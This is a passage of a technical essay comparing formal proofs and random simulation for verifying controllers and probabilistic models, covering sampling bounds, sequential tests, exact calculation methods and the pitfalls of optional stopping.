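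The shorter proofs are weaker for the same reason that interval bounds were loose in the two-unit network. When two quantities depend on the same number, bounding them separately lets that number take a different value in each. The refinement in the table reduces this error, and leaving it out halves the guarantee. The shorter proofs also accumulate small errors. The weight that a network gives to each number depends on a product of several matrices, and one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of that product. Replacing the whole product with this pattern causes little error. Simplifying each matrix separately takes less computation but leaves a small error in each, and Gross and colleagues could not show that these errors partly cancel. They had to assume the worst combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the final bound useless.

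Later work found the same trade-off in other networks. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They showed that part of it approximates an integral by adding up rectangles. The approximation was off by 3% to 5% when measured on all inputs. Their short proof could guarantee only an upper limit of 48% to 70% on the error, depending on which component of the calculation they examined.

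*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tested 100 networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Running a network on every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that all 100 were completely accurate. A proof based on an explanation of how the networks worked took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, with a guarantee close to 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee turned out not to work the way the explanation described. Among the 55 networks that showed no such mismatch, the average guarantee was 91.7%. A proof based on a rival explanation guaranteed 0% for all 100.

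People had to design each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes automating this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all layers of the first using a shared set of features. The proof measures how much this description differs from the real network and carries the error forward from layer to layer. If each layer could triple an error, four layers could multiply it by 81, and each layer could also add new errors. In experiments on a language model with 33 million parameters, the resulting error bounds were informative for individual layers of one type but not for the whole model. The researchers expect that tighter bounds will generally require longer proofs.

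### What a fixed budget guarantees

For any computing budget, some analytical method will finish in time with a true bound, though that bound may be only that p lies between 0 and 1. In general, nothing guarantees a tighter bound, and engineers may not find out how tight it is until they have used up the budget. With sampling, an engineer can work out before the first run that 20,000 runs will estimate p to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, however the controller behaves. The same number of random sequences would give the same guarantee for the accuracy of any of Gross and colleagues' networks, including those for which the proofs that took the least computation guaranteed almost nothing.

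Some analytical bounds do have a predictable width. In the two-unit network, the interval bound never exceeds the true maximum by more than the width of a piece, so we can calculate beforehand that 16 pieces are enough. But each additional input multiplies the number of pieces. At 16 pieces per input, an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, which has five inputs, would need about a million pieces. For a small color image with 3,072 values, the number of pieces would be 3,700 digits long. Cleverer splitting often avoids most of this work, but verifying neural networks is computationally hard, so it is unlikely that any method always can. The 20,000 random runs are enough for the same precision in both cases, although each run may take longer on the larger network.

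Some verifiers offer both proofs and probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues describe NNV, a program that tries a rough analysis first and moves on to finer ones until it finds a proof or runs out of time. Its developers have added a statistical method that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

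## Why random simulation always has an estimate ready

The accuracy of an estimate from random simulation depends mainly on the number of runs and very little on the system being simulated.

### A running average of failures

Suppose the simulator picks each scenario independently from the stated distribution, and give each run a score of 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. A run has probability p of scoring 1, so its expected score is p. The estimate after n runs, written p̂, is their average score:

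p̂ = number of failures / n

Since every score has an expected value of p, the average does too, whether n is 10 or 10,000. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased, meaning that it may be too high or too low in any one simulation, but the errors average out over many repetitions. To update the estimate, the computer only has to keep count of runs and failures. Unlike the steps of a proof, random runs don't depend on one another, so the first 5,000 runs are still usable if the computer stops before reaching 20,000.

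This reasoning assumes that the engineer sets the number of runs in advance. Someone who watches the results and stops when they look good needs different methods. A time limit can also bias the estimate, though less. If a simulated collision ends a run early, failing runs take less time than passing ones, and slightly too many of the runs completed by the deadline will be failures. This bias is negligible after thousands of runs, and it does not affect the aircraft controller, whose runs all take one second.

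### How many runs are enough

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. After one run, it can only be 0% or 100%. In 1959 the statistician Masashi Okamoto proved a limit on how often an average of pass-or-fail scores can be badly wrong, and Wassily Hoeffding extended it to other bounded quantities in 1963. For n independent runs:

probability that p̂ is off by ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The proof multiplies one factor for each run, e^(λ(X − p)), where X is the run's score and λ is any positive number. Because the runs are independent, the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. Each of these is at most e^(λ²/8), because every score lies between 0 and 1. If the estimate is too high by ε or more, the product is at least e^(λnε). The chance that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level, so the chance of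 such an error is at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). This bound is smallest when λ = 4ε, which gives e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers estimates that are too low, and adding the two bounds gives 2e^(−2nε²).

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, set this limit equal to the error probability δ and solve for the number of runs:

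n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the number of runs is ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²), which rounds up to 18,445. At one second each, the runs take a little over five hours.

Halving the tolerance requires four times as many runs, because ε is squared. Lowering the error probability adds far fewer runs, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Reducing it from 5% to one in a million at the same tolerance takes 72,544 runs, slightly fewer than halving the tolerance would take.

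An engineer who knows the number of runs but not the tolerance can solve the formula for the tolerance. The table gives the error margin for the controller at 95% confidence, provided the engineer chooses one row beforehand.

| Runs | Time | Error margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | under 2 minutes | ±13.6 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | ±4.3 points |
| 5,000 | 1 hour 23 minutes | ±1.9 points |
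| 18,445 | 5 hours 7 minutes | ±1.0 point |
| 73,778 | 20 hours 30 minutes | ±0.5 points |

The Okamoto–Hoeffding bound is simple but requires more runs than necessary. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each possible number of failures instead of an upper limit. With 300 failures in 20,000 runs, its upper end is the highest p at which 300 or fewer failures would still have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the lowest p at which 300 or more would. Budde and colleagues calculate that this interval needs 9,701 runs for the same tolerance and confidence, even in the worst case, when half the runs fail. They recommend it and advise against using the older bound to estimate probabilities.

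The difference is larger when failures are uncommon. For the controller's 300 failures, the Okamoto–Hoeffding interval runs from 0.54% to 2.46%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval from about 1.34% to 1.68%.

### Why the number of scenarios drops out

Neither calculation uses the total number of scenarios. If 1.5% of scenarios fail, a random run has a 1.5% chance of failing, whether there are a million scenarios or a trillion. The total affects the scores only through p, so 18,445 runs are enough in both cases.

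Random simulation can give an estimate even when the set of scenarios is infinite. In *On Optimizing Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems via Statistical Model Checking*, Picchiami estimated the average pointing error of a simulated Apollo lunar module whose sensors failed and recovered at random moments. Those moments vary continuously, so no list could contain every scenario, but random runs gave an estimate with a stated tolerance and confidence. Picchiami set the tolerance as a percentage of the average being estimated, which is stricter than a fixed margin when that average is small.

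Simulation also needs little memory. For eight components with ten states each, a program that explores all 100 million combined states may have to store a great many of them, but a simulator only needs the current state of each component, which is eight numbers. Budde and colleagues describe the growth in the number of states as the original motivation for statistical model checking.

However, sampling requires every run to end. If the specification has no time limit, the simulator must detect when a run can no longer lead to a violation, which may require storing all of the model's states.

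The guarantee also depends on every score lying between 0 and 1. Costs or repair times may have no upper limit, and an outcome too rare to appear in the sample can be large enough to dominate the average. When Budde and colleagues tested a textbook 95% interval on a small model of this kind, the interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time after 500 runs.

### Drawing scenarios after the failures are in place

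Random sampling needs 18,445 runs to give an estimate within 1 percentage point, if we accept a 5% chance of a larger error. With a million scenarios, a fixed order needs 980,000 runs for the same margin, about 53 times as many. With a billion scenarios, the fixed order would need 980 million runs, while random sampling would still need 18,445.

An adversary can arrange failures to evade a fixed testing order but not a random one, because the failures are already in place when the simulator draws its scenarios. Suppose the adversary makes 15,000 scenarios fail. Each random draw has a 1.5% chance of hitting one of them, whether they are the last 15,000 on the list, the 15,000 fastest encounters, or scattered with no pattern. Some possible samples are badly misleading, such as one with no failures, and the adversary can influence which ones. But no arrangement makes more than 5% of the possible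 samples give an estimate that is off by a percentage point or more. The guarantee therefore holds for every controller, even one designed to mislead the test, as long as the designer could not foresee the draw.

Computers usually generate the scenarios with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that expands a short starting value, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can predict every scenario, so against such an adversary the method is no better than checking scenarios in a fixed order. It still works well for ordinary engineering faults because they are unrelated to the seed.

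Random sampling helps much less with the universal question. If exactly one of the million scenarios fails, a random sample of 18,445 different scenarios has about a 1.8% chance of including it. Otherwise, the engineer sees no failures and estimates p as zero. That estimate is off by only one in a million, 10,000 times less than the tolerance, but the controller still has an undetected fault. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the engineer would have to run 950,000 different scenarios, almost as many as an exhaustive check.

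### Running every scenario in random order

An engineer who plans to simulate every scenario can shuffle them first to get a useful guarantee before the run finishes. Mancini and colleagues did this for two simulated controllers, one that balances a pendulum on a moving cart and one that regulates the fuel in a gasoline engine whose sensors can fail. Each scenario was a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor faults, at set times. They prepared four sets of scenarios, ranging from 3.2 million to 35.6 million. They simulated the two smaller sets, of 3.2 million and 4.0 million, in full, but the larger two would have taken too long.

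Their software divides the scenarios into slices, one for each processor core, shuffles each slice, and runs each scenario exactly once. While the check is under way, the software gives an upper limit on the omission probability, which is the chance that the check has found no failure so far and at least one failing scenario remains:

omission probability ≤ 1 − smallest fraction completed in any slice

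Suppose at least one scenario fails, and pick any one that does. It belongs to some slice, and the shuffle is equally likely to put it at any position in that slice. If the computer has completed 90% of the slice, there is a 10% chance that it has not reached this scenario. The limit uses the least complete slice because the only failing scenario might be there. If one slice is 60% complete and all the others are 90% complete, the limit is 40%.

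This differs from the chance that a failure remains, given that every run so far has passed. Suppose every controller from a factory has exactly one failing scenario in a million. After 900,000 scenarios in random order, 10% of these controllers will have a clean record, exactly as the limit allows. But each of those still has a failure among its untested scenarios, so the chance of a remaining failure given a clean record is 100%. If half the factory's controllers had no failing scenario, that chance would be about 9%. To calculate it, the engineer needs to know how common faulty controllers are, and cannot learn that from runs of a single controller.

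The limit shows how reliable the procedure is. An engineer who approves every controller with a clean record at 90% confidence will approve a given faulty controller at most 10% of the time. Once every scenario in the set has passed, the limit is zero and the runs amount to a proof for the whole set.

Shuffling can make the simulation much slower, though. The simulator saves time by storing intermediate states, so that it doesn't have to repeat the beginning that several scenarios share. In random order, those scenarios are far apart, and the simulator may run out of room for stored states before it can reuse them. With 128 processes in parallel, the pendulum check took about 85 hours in random order, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes in the original order. With 512 processes, and therefore smaller slices, it took about 2 hours instead of 1 hour 13 minutes. For the engine, also with 512 processes,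 shuffling added only 9% to the running time.

Mancini and colleagues could also predict when the check would finish, which is rarely possible with a proof search. Once the computers had completed 30% of the scenarios, forecasts based on that share were within 30% of the true finishing time.

### How much randomness the estimate needs

Choosing one scenario from a million takes about 20 random bits, so 18,445 independent draws take about 370,000 bits. Two random numbers can be enough if the engineer accepts more runs. The engineer numbers the scenarios from 0 and picks two whole numbers, a and b, at random from 0 to 1,000,002. The engineer then runs scenarios a, a + b, a + 2b and so on, subtracting 1,000,003 whenever the number reaches or exceeds it. Because 1,000,003 is prime, any two of these choices are independent, although larger groups are not. The three numbers without a scenario count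 as passes, which changes p by at most three in a million.

Independence between pairs is enough to calculate how widely the average varies. Chebyshev's inequality, a simpler limit, then guarantees an estimate within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence after about 50,000 runs. These runs take nearly 14 hours instead of five, but only a and b are chosen at random.

A deterministic program could avoid those two random choices by trying every possible pair, but there are about a trillion pairs, so this would take more work than running all million scenarios. If the program has only black-box access, meaning that it can run the controller but not examine how it works, the adversary argument applies to every deterministic method, so the reduction in runs requires randomness.

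### When the checker can read the description

The adversary argument no longer applies if the checker can read a complete description of the system. Suppose the description is a circuit of 1,000 AND, OR and NOT gates that takes a 100-bit scenario number and outputs 1 if the controller fails. There are about 10^30 scenarios, and an unrestricted adversary could choose any subset of them to fail. Circuits of this size can produce only a tiny fraction of those subsets, because there are fewer than 2^21,810 such circuits.

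This limit on the adversary means that a good fixed list of test scenarios must exist. For any one circuit of this size, the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound shows that 80 million random scenarios have only a tiny chance of giving an estimate that is off by a percentage point or more. These chances add up to less than 1 over all such circuits, so at least one list of 80 million scenarios gives an estimate within a percentage point for every one of them. An engineer with that list would need no randomness, but the argument gives no practical way to find it.

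Calculating p exactly is probably much harder. Counting the inputs that make a circuit output 1 is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. A fast way to count them would show whether the count is zero, which would answer the universal question for every circuit and prove that P = NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow describes P versus NP as still open and predicts that P and NP are different.

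Two AI results from 2026 are relevant to exact counting. In October, OpenAI found an algorithm that counts the solutions of logical formulas with short clauses in somewhat less than exponential time, though Computational Complexity predicts that it will never outperform the programs people already use to find solutions. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, so circuits made only of additions and multiplications cannot efficiently compute a quantity called the permanent. Computing the permanent is as hard as any counting problem in #P. This does not rule out fast exact counting, because ordinary circuits may be much more powerful.

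An approximate count may not need randomness. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the corresponding class for programs that make random choices and give a wrong answer at most a third of the time. Most complexity theorists expect that P = BPP. Estimating p without randomness would require a slightly stronger version of this equality that covers promise problems, in which a program only has to be right on inputs that meet a stated condition.

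That version would give a deterministic estimate of p. For each whole percentage t from 1 to 99, a program would decide whether p is at least half a percentage point above t or at least half a point below it, with either answer acceptable in between. A program that uses random runs can decide every such question in polynomial time, so a deterministic program could too. If t is the lowest percentage for which the answer is "below", or 100 if there is none, then p lies between t − 1.5% and t + 0.5%, so t − 0.5% is within 1 percentage point of p.

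Nobody has proved that P = BPP, and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (October 2026) still assumes it. One obstacle is identity testing, the problem of deciding whether two circuits made of additions and multiplications always give the same result. In *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) explain that evaluating the circuits at a random point solves this problem quickly, while the best deterministic methods they know of for general circuits take exponential time.

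Random runs also do well on identity testing, even though it is a universal question, because two different polynomials of low degree differ almost everywhere. Suppose the circuits compute different polynomials of degree at most 100, and the program picks each input at random from the whole numbers up to a million. The results then agree with probability at most 100 in a million, so one run catches the difference at least 99.99% of the time. No such rule applies to the aircraft controller, which could fail in just one scenario.

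### Programs with very little memory

Randomness is unnecessary for programs that use very little memory. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, enough to keep track of a few positions in the input. BPL also allows coin tosses and, like BPP, a one-third chance of error. In 2026 OpenAI proved that L = BPL, a result that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discussed that October in "The Mathocalypse". According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the previous best deterministic method needed memory close to the logarithm raised to the power 1.5.

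According to *Simulating Space Bounded Read-k PTMs with Space Bounded Read-Once PTMs* (Cheng, Huang and Wu, 2026), OpenAI's preprint also gives a deterministic approximation of the probability that such a program answers "yes". If "yes" means that a run violates the specification, this is an estimate of p. The result covers random simulation of a model whose states and probabilities appear in one long list, because the simulator only has to store its current place in the list and the number of steps it has taken.

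A controller with 100 bits of memory can have about 10^30 states, which is far too many to list, but a simulator can work out each new state as it needs it. For models with few enough states to list, engineers could already calculate p exactly in polynomial time by solving a set of linear equations, one for each state.

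## Measured cost of accuracy in simulation and in exact calculation

If a model's states fit in a computer's memory, engineers can either calculate its failure probability or estimate it from random runs, so researchers can time both methods on the same question. *Numerical vs. statistical probabilistic model checking* (Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2006) reports such timings for threshold questions, such as whether two message queues have less than a 50% chance of both filling up within a set time.

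### Calculating the probability tick by tick

Their models were continuous-time Markov chains, systems that jump between states at random moments and whose future depends only on their current state. Each possible jump has a rate. If a jump with a rate of 9 per hour were the only one possible, it would take 1/9 of an hour on average.

In one example, a working machine degrades at a rate of 1 per hour. Once degraded, it returns to working order at a rate of 9 per hour and breaks down at a rate of 1 per hour. The specification requires that it not break down within five hours.

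The machine leaves the degraded state ten times as fast as it leaves the working state, which makes the calculation awkward. Uniformisation, a method that A. Jensen proposed in 1953, puts all states on one clock. The clock ticks randomly at a rate q, which must be at least the highest total rate of leaving any state, here 10 per hour. At each tick, a degraded machine has a 90% chance of returning to working order and a 10% chance of breaking down. A working machine has a 10% chance of degrading and a 90% chance of staying as it is.

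The failure probability within a time t is then a sum over every possible number of ticks, k:

p = sum of (chance of exactly k ticks in time t) × (chance of a violation within k ticks)

The number of ticks follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of random events, with an average of qt, which is 50 in this example. The program calculates the chance of a violation within k ticks using one round per tick, much as in value iteration. For the machine, p is about 36.2%.

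The sum has infinitely many terms, so the program has to cut it off. After 87 ticks, the remaining terms add up to less than one in a million, and after 101 ticks to less than one in ten billion. Making the error limit 10,000 times smaller therefore takes 16% more work, whereas the same improvement with random runs takes 100 million times as many runs. In slides with the same title as the 2006 paper, Parker, Norman and colleagues report that they could set the error limit to one in ten billion without a noticeable slowdown.

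Each round of the exact calculation goes once through the table of rates, which has M non-zero entries, one for each possible jump. The total time is roughly proportional to q × t × M. A simulated run makes at most about q × t jumps on average, so N runs take time proportional to q × t × N. Which method is faster therefore depends mainly on whether M or N is larger. M usually grows at least as fast as the number of states, while N does not depend directly on the number of states.

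### Testing until one outcome is far enough ahead

Deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold can take far fewer runs than estimating the probability. Younes and colleagues used the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each run, the test either stops with an answer or continues with another run.

Suppose p must be below 50%, with an indifference region from 49.5% to 50.5%, so the tolerance ε is half a percentage point. The error probability δ is 1%, both for accepting a bad system and for rejecting a good one. The test compares the hypotheses that p is p₀ = 0.495 and that p is p₁ = 0.505. After n runs with f failures, it calculates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable these results are if p is p₁ than if it is p₀:

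R = [p₁^f × (1 − p₁)^(n − f)] / [p₀^f × (1 − p₀)^(n − f)]

The engineer rejects the system once R reaches (1 − δ)/δ, or 99, and accepts it once R falls to δ/(1 − δ), or 1/99. The engineer continues the runs while R is between those limits.

Every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least 99 times as probable under p₁ as under p₀. The total probability of these sequences is at most 1 under p₁, so it is at most 1/99, or about 1%, under p₀. The same reasoning applies to wrong acceptances.

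With these settings, each failure multiplies R by about 1.02 and each pass divides it by the same amount. The test ends when the number of failures and the number of passes differ by 230, so a system that never fails needs 230 runs.

If half of all runs fail, the lead moves up or down by 1 at random. A lead of L becomes L + 1 or L − 1, and the average of (L + 1)² and (L − 1)² is L² + 1. The square of the lead therefore grows by 1 per run on average, so reaching 230 takes an average of 230² = 52,900 runs.

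The average number of runs falls quickly as p moves away from the threshold, to about 22,500 if p is 49.5%, 2,300 if it is 45% and 290 if it is 10%. The test takes longest inside the indifference region, where either verdict is acceptable. Even there, it averages about half the 105,967 runs that the fixed-sample formula requires for an estimate with the same ε and δ. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average at either edge of the region.

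However, this efficient test has no maximum number of runs, so it may not finish within a fixed budget. If half of all runs fail, a budget of 20,000 runs has about a 79% chance of running out before the test reaches a verdict. Younes and colleagues mention an earlier variant that returns a result whenever the user stops it.

The aircraft controller is an easier case. With a limit of 1%, an indifference region from 0.5% to 1.5%, and a δ of 5%, Wald's test needs about 400 runs on average to reject a controller that fails in 1.5% of scenarios, according to his approximate formula. Those runs take less than ten minutes. Estimating the failure rate to within half a percentage point would take more than 20 hours under the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound. Budde and colleagues consider Wald's test sound as long as users treat the indifference region as its margin of error.

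### Results of the 2006 experiments

Younes and colleagues ran both methods on a 500 MHz computer and gave each 700 MB of memory. Besides the two queues, they modeled a server that visits a ring of stations in turn. They asked whether the server had at least a 50% chance of reaching a station with a waiting message within a set time.

The calculation, called the numerical method, stored three eight-byte numbers for every state. That alone limited it to about 31 million states, and in practice it managed about 27 million. The simulator stored only the current state and never ran out of memory. Larger computers have raised the limit on calculation, but the server model has roughly n × 2^n states for n stations, so 700 MB is enough for about 20 stations and a terabyte for only about 30.

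For a given time bound, calculation time was proportional to the number of states. Simulation time depended on run length and on how close p was to the threshold. In the queue model, the number of states grows with the square of the queues' capacity, while run length grows only in proportion to capacity.

Younes and colleagues then varied the accuracy for a server with ten stations. When they cut the error probabilities δ from 10^−2 to 10^−4, the simulation took roughly twice as long. When they cut the half-width ε of the indifference region by the same factor, it took about 100 times as long. Both results follow from the lead that ends the test, which is approximately ln(1/δ)/(4ε) for a threshold of 50%, so δ has only a logarithmic effect.

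| Error probability δ | Indifference region | Runs if none fail | Average runs if half fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% to 50.5% | 230 | 52,900 |
| 0.01% | 49.5% to 50.5% | 461 | 212,521 |
| 1% | 49.995% to 50.005% | 22,976 | about 528 million |

The measured increases apply when p lies clearly outside the region, so they match the column in which no runs fail. With p exactly at the threshold, a region 100 times narrower takes 10,000 times as many runs, the same increase as for an estimate. A threshold question is therefore much easier than an estimate only when p is not close to the threshold.

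Changing the precision of the calculation barely affected its running time. With error probabilities of 10^−4, simulation took about as long as calculation when the region's half-width was about 0.007 percentage points. Simulation was faster for wider regions, even though this model had only on the order of 10,000 states.

Calculation also did well on long time bounds. In the queue model, the probabilities eventually settled and the program could skip the remaining rounds, whereas the simulated runs kept getting longer. But this shortcut weakens the guarantee, because the program used the same kind of stopping rule that gave a badly wrong answer in the flight example for value iteration.

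### Combining the methods for nested probabilities

Some specifications contain one probability inside another. In an example from Younes and colleagues, a robot crosses a grid where a janitor moves at random and sometimes blocks its way. The robot must have at least a 90% chance of reaching the far corner within 100 time units while keeping, at every point until it arrives, at least a 50% chance of contacting its base within the next 7 time units.

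Simulation alone handles this badly because it needs a separate test of the 50% requirement in every state along every run. Each of those tests can be wrong, so the test of the whole journey needs a narrower indifference region and more runs to allow for their errors. Uniformisation can calculate the chance of contacting the base from all states at once, in about the time it takes for one state.

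The mixed method starts with that calculation and stores the result for every state, then simulates the robot's journey and looks up the stored result at each step. Its running time is roughly proportional to 100 × N for the journey plus 7 × M for the contact requirement, compared with 107 × M for calculation alone. If the journey needs few runs compared with the number of possible jumps, the mixed method takes about 7% as long as calculation alone. In the experiments, it was faster on the larger models.

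The mixed method is still limited by memory. To calculate a probability for every state, it has to store a fourth number per state, which reduces the maximum on the 2006 computer to about 23 million states.

### Later competitions and case studies

Developers of these programs have since compared them in a series of friendly competitions. *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*, by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, reports on the 2020 competition, which set 100 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. A simulator called modes was entered for 32 of them. It was the fastest program on 24 of the 32 when answers had to be within 5% of the true value with 95% confidence, but on only 8 when they had to be within 0.1%. These counts exclude a version of the model checker Storm that selected its algorithms automatically and performed best overall.

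The stricter tolerance was 50 times smaller, which requires about 2,500 times as many simulation runs. Most of the other programs calculated their answers, so the change affected them much less.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition in which one problem was to find the chance that a hypothetical computer system fails, which is about 0.022%. After one minute, two simulators using plain random sampling each had a margin of error of ±0.003 percentage points. After 30 minutes, each margin was ±0.0005 points. Running 30 times as long made the margin about six times narrower, close to the square root of 30, which is about 5.5.

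Another entrant, RAGTIMER, used simulation to find ways a rare event could happen, then calculated a guaranteed lower limit on its probability from the states involved. For one chemical reaction model, this limit was 3.0 × 10^−7, just under the true probability of 3.06 × 10^−7. For another, it was 2.8 × 10^−18, too far below the true probability of 1.7 × 10^−7 to be useful. On the second model, the tool modes used special techniques for rare events and produced an estimate with a margin of about ±24% after one minute.

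Simulation has also kept its advantage on very large models. *Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems* (Waddoups, Boe and colleagues, 2025) studies grids of routers that carry data between parts of a chip. Sudden changes in traffic can disturb the chip's power supply and corrupt the data. Earlier researchers calculated the probability of such disturbances for a 2 × 2 grid, and Waddoups and colleagues estimated it from random runs for grids of up to 8 × 8.

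The smaller grid has 12 connected buffers where data can wait, and the larger one has 288. Even if each buffer could only be full or empty, the number of combinations would rise from 4,096 to about 5 × 10^86. Simulation avoids listing them, but Waddoups and colleagues note that simulating rare events may take hundreds of thousands of runs.

On smaller models, simulation and exhaustive search may need similar amounts of time and memory. *Verification of Digital Twins using Classical and Statistical Model Checking* (2025) reports this result for a digital twin, a software model that mirrors a physical system. Only the exhaustive search could prove that the system never reaches a deadlock, a state in which it can do nothing further, because that claim covers every possible run.

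### When each method is faster

Comparing M with N gives a rough break-even point. By the fixed-sample formula, a million runs give an estimate to within about 0.14 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a model with a million possible jumps, simulation is therefore likely to be faster if a wider margin is acceptable, and exact calculation is likely to be faster if the margin must be narrower. With a billion possible jumps, the break-even point is about 0.004 percentage points. These comparisons assume that simulating one jump takes as long as processing one entry in the table of rates, and that the table fits in memory.

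Models that leave some choices open are harder to simulate, because those choices have to be made first. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) tests simulators that try out randomly selected strategies for making them. On one scheduling problem, an exhaustive calculation took 7.6 seconds for 409,000 states and 1.4 minutes for 1.86 million. The simulators took between 5.7 and 13 seconds in both cases, but their results had a multiplicative error of about 7 to 20. Their speed on the larger model is therefore useful only if a very rough answer is acceptable.

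Realistic delays are harder to handle by exact calculation than by simulation. In a continuous-time Markov chain, a part that has run for ten years is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one, but real parts wear out, and inspections happen at roughly fixed intervals. Younes and colleagues point out that simulation works just as well with such delays, provided the computer can generate them quickly, while calculation needs more elaborate methods.

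For stochastic automata, which model such delays with random timers, simulation was the only effective general method until recently. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri, 2026) presents a way to calculate upper and lower limits on the probability. The method divides the possible values of each timer into intervals, selects an interval at random, then uses the best or worst value within it.

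For example, if a part's lifetime is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 years, the chance that it fails within 2.2 years is 44%. With two equal intervals, the method can only show that this chance is between 0% and 50%. With ten, it narrows the range to between 40% and 50%. D'Argenio and colleagues report that their prototype works well on models of reasonable size, even with many intervals. But more intervals mean more states, so extra accuracy takes more computation here than with uniformisation.

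## Stopping at any time without losing the stated confidence

Random simulation can give an estimate at any moment, but the usual error margin is valid only if the engineer chose the number of runs before seeing any results. An engineer who watches the results and stops when they look good will be wrong more often than the stated error probability, δ, allows. Statisticians call this optional stopping.

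### How watching the results causes errors

Suppose each run of a system has a 50% chance of failing, and an engineer stops as soon as passes outnumber failures. Half the time the first run passes, and the engineer stops there with an estimated failure probability of 0%. Otherwise the engineer continues until passes take the lead. The chance of stopping within 100 runs is 92%. Every reported estimate is below 50%, and with no limit on the number of runs, the estimates average about 21%. The runs themselves are random, so the stopping rule causes all of the error.

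A 95% interval around the estimate has at most a 5% chance of missing p, the true failure probability, if the engineer calculates it only once. Each further look at the data produces a new interval, which could also miss. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated the chance that at least one interval misses when the looks are equally spaced and the average is normally distributed. It is 8.3% with two looks, 14% with five and 25% with twenty.

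Suppose the engineer checks the 95% confidence interval twenty times, once after every 1,000 of the aircraft controller's 20,000 runs, and stops at the first interval that lies entirely above or below the permitted limit. If p equals that limit, the engineer will report a false result about 25% of the time while claiming 95% confidence.

With unlimited looks, this chance rises to 100% because of the law of the iterated logarithm. Aleksandr Khinchin proved the law for pass-or-fail scores in 1924, and *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives it in a form that covers averages in general. After n runs, the typical error of an estimate is σ/√n, where the standard deviation σ measures how much single runs vary. If the runs continue forever, the error keeps returning to almost √(2 ln ln n) times its typical size.

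This multiplier has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. It reaches 1.96, the multiplier in the usual 95% interval, at about 900 runs, and 3 only at about 10^39 runs. An interval whose width is any fixed multiple of the typical error will therefore miss p infinitely often. To stay valid at all times, an error margin has to shrink slightly more slowly than 1/√n.

### Fixing the budget or the precision beforehand

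A fixed budget makes optional stopping easy to avoid. The engineer decides on 20,000 runs, completes them all and calculates one Clopper–Pearson interval at the end. Looking at the results along the way does not affect the interval's stated confidence as long as it cannot change the number of runs.

An engineer may instead fix the precision, for example a tolerance of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson interval needs 9,701 runs for this in the worst case but far fewer if failures are rare. Budde and colleagues explain that it is unsound in general to save runs by recalculating the interval after each one and stopping once it is narrow enough, because the interval's width depends on the estimate. Samples that happen to contain too few failures give narrower intervals, so the engineer is more likely to stop on them.

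This can go badly wrong with the textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which has zero width if no run has failed. Suppose a program must complete at least 100 runs before it can stop, and the controller fails in 1.5% of scenarios. There is a 22% chance that the first 100 runs all pass, and the program then stops and reports with 95% confidence that p is exactly zero.

Yuan Shih Chow and Herbert Robbins proved in 1965 that the coverage of this procedure approaches the stated level as the tolerance shrinks toward zero, but it may be too low for any particular tolerance. Using the Clopper–Pearson interval in the same way reduces the problem, but Budde and colleagues still found values of p for which the coverage was below the stated 90%.

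They describe a sound two-stage alternative. The engineer uses part of δ for a rough first interval, then uses the worst case within that interval to calculate how many more runs are needed. If 1,000 runs of the controller produced 15 failures, the engineer could conclude with 99% confidence that p is below about 2.8%. That leaves an error probability of 4% for the second stage, which needs roughly 1,300 new runs. The total is about 2,300 runs instead of 9,701.

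### Splitting the error probability between looks

An engineer who wants to be free to stop for any reason needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain p with probability at least 1 − δ. Ordinary 95% intervals each have at least a 95% chance of containing p, but the chance that all of them do can be lower. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea to work by Donald Darling and Robbins in 1967. They also prove that a series is a confidence sequence exactly when the interval at the moment the engineer stops contains p with probability at least 1 − δ, however the engineer chooses that moment.

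The simplest way to build one is to divide δ between the looks. Suppose the engineer looks after 1,000 runs, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, and allows look number i an error probability of

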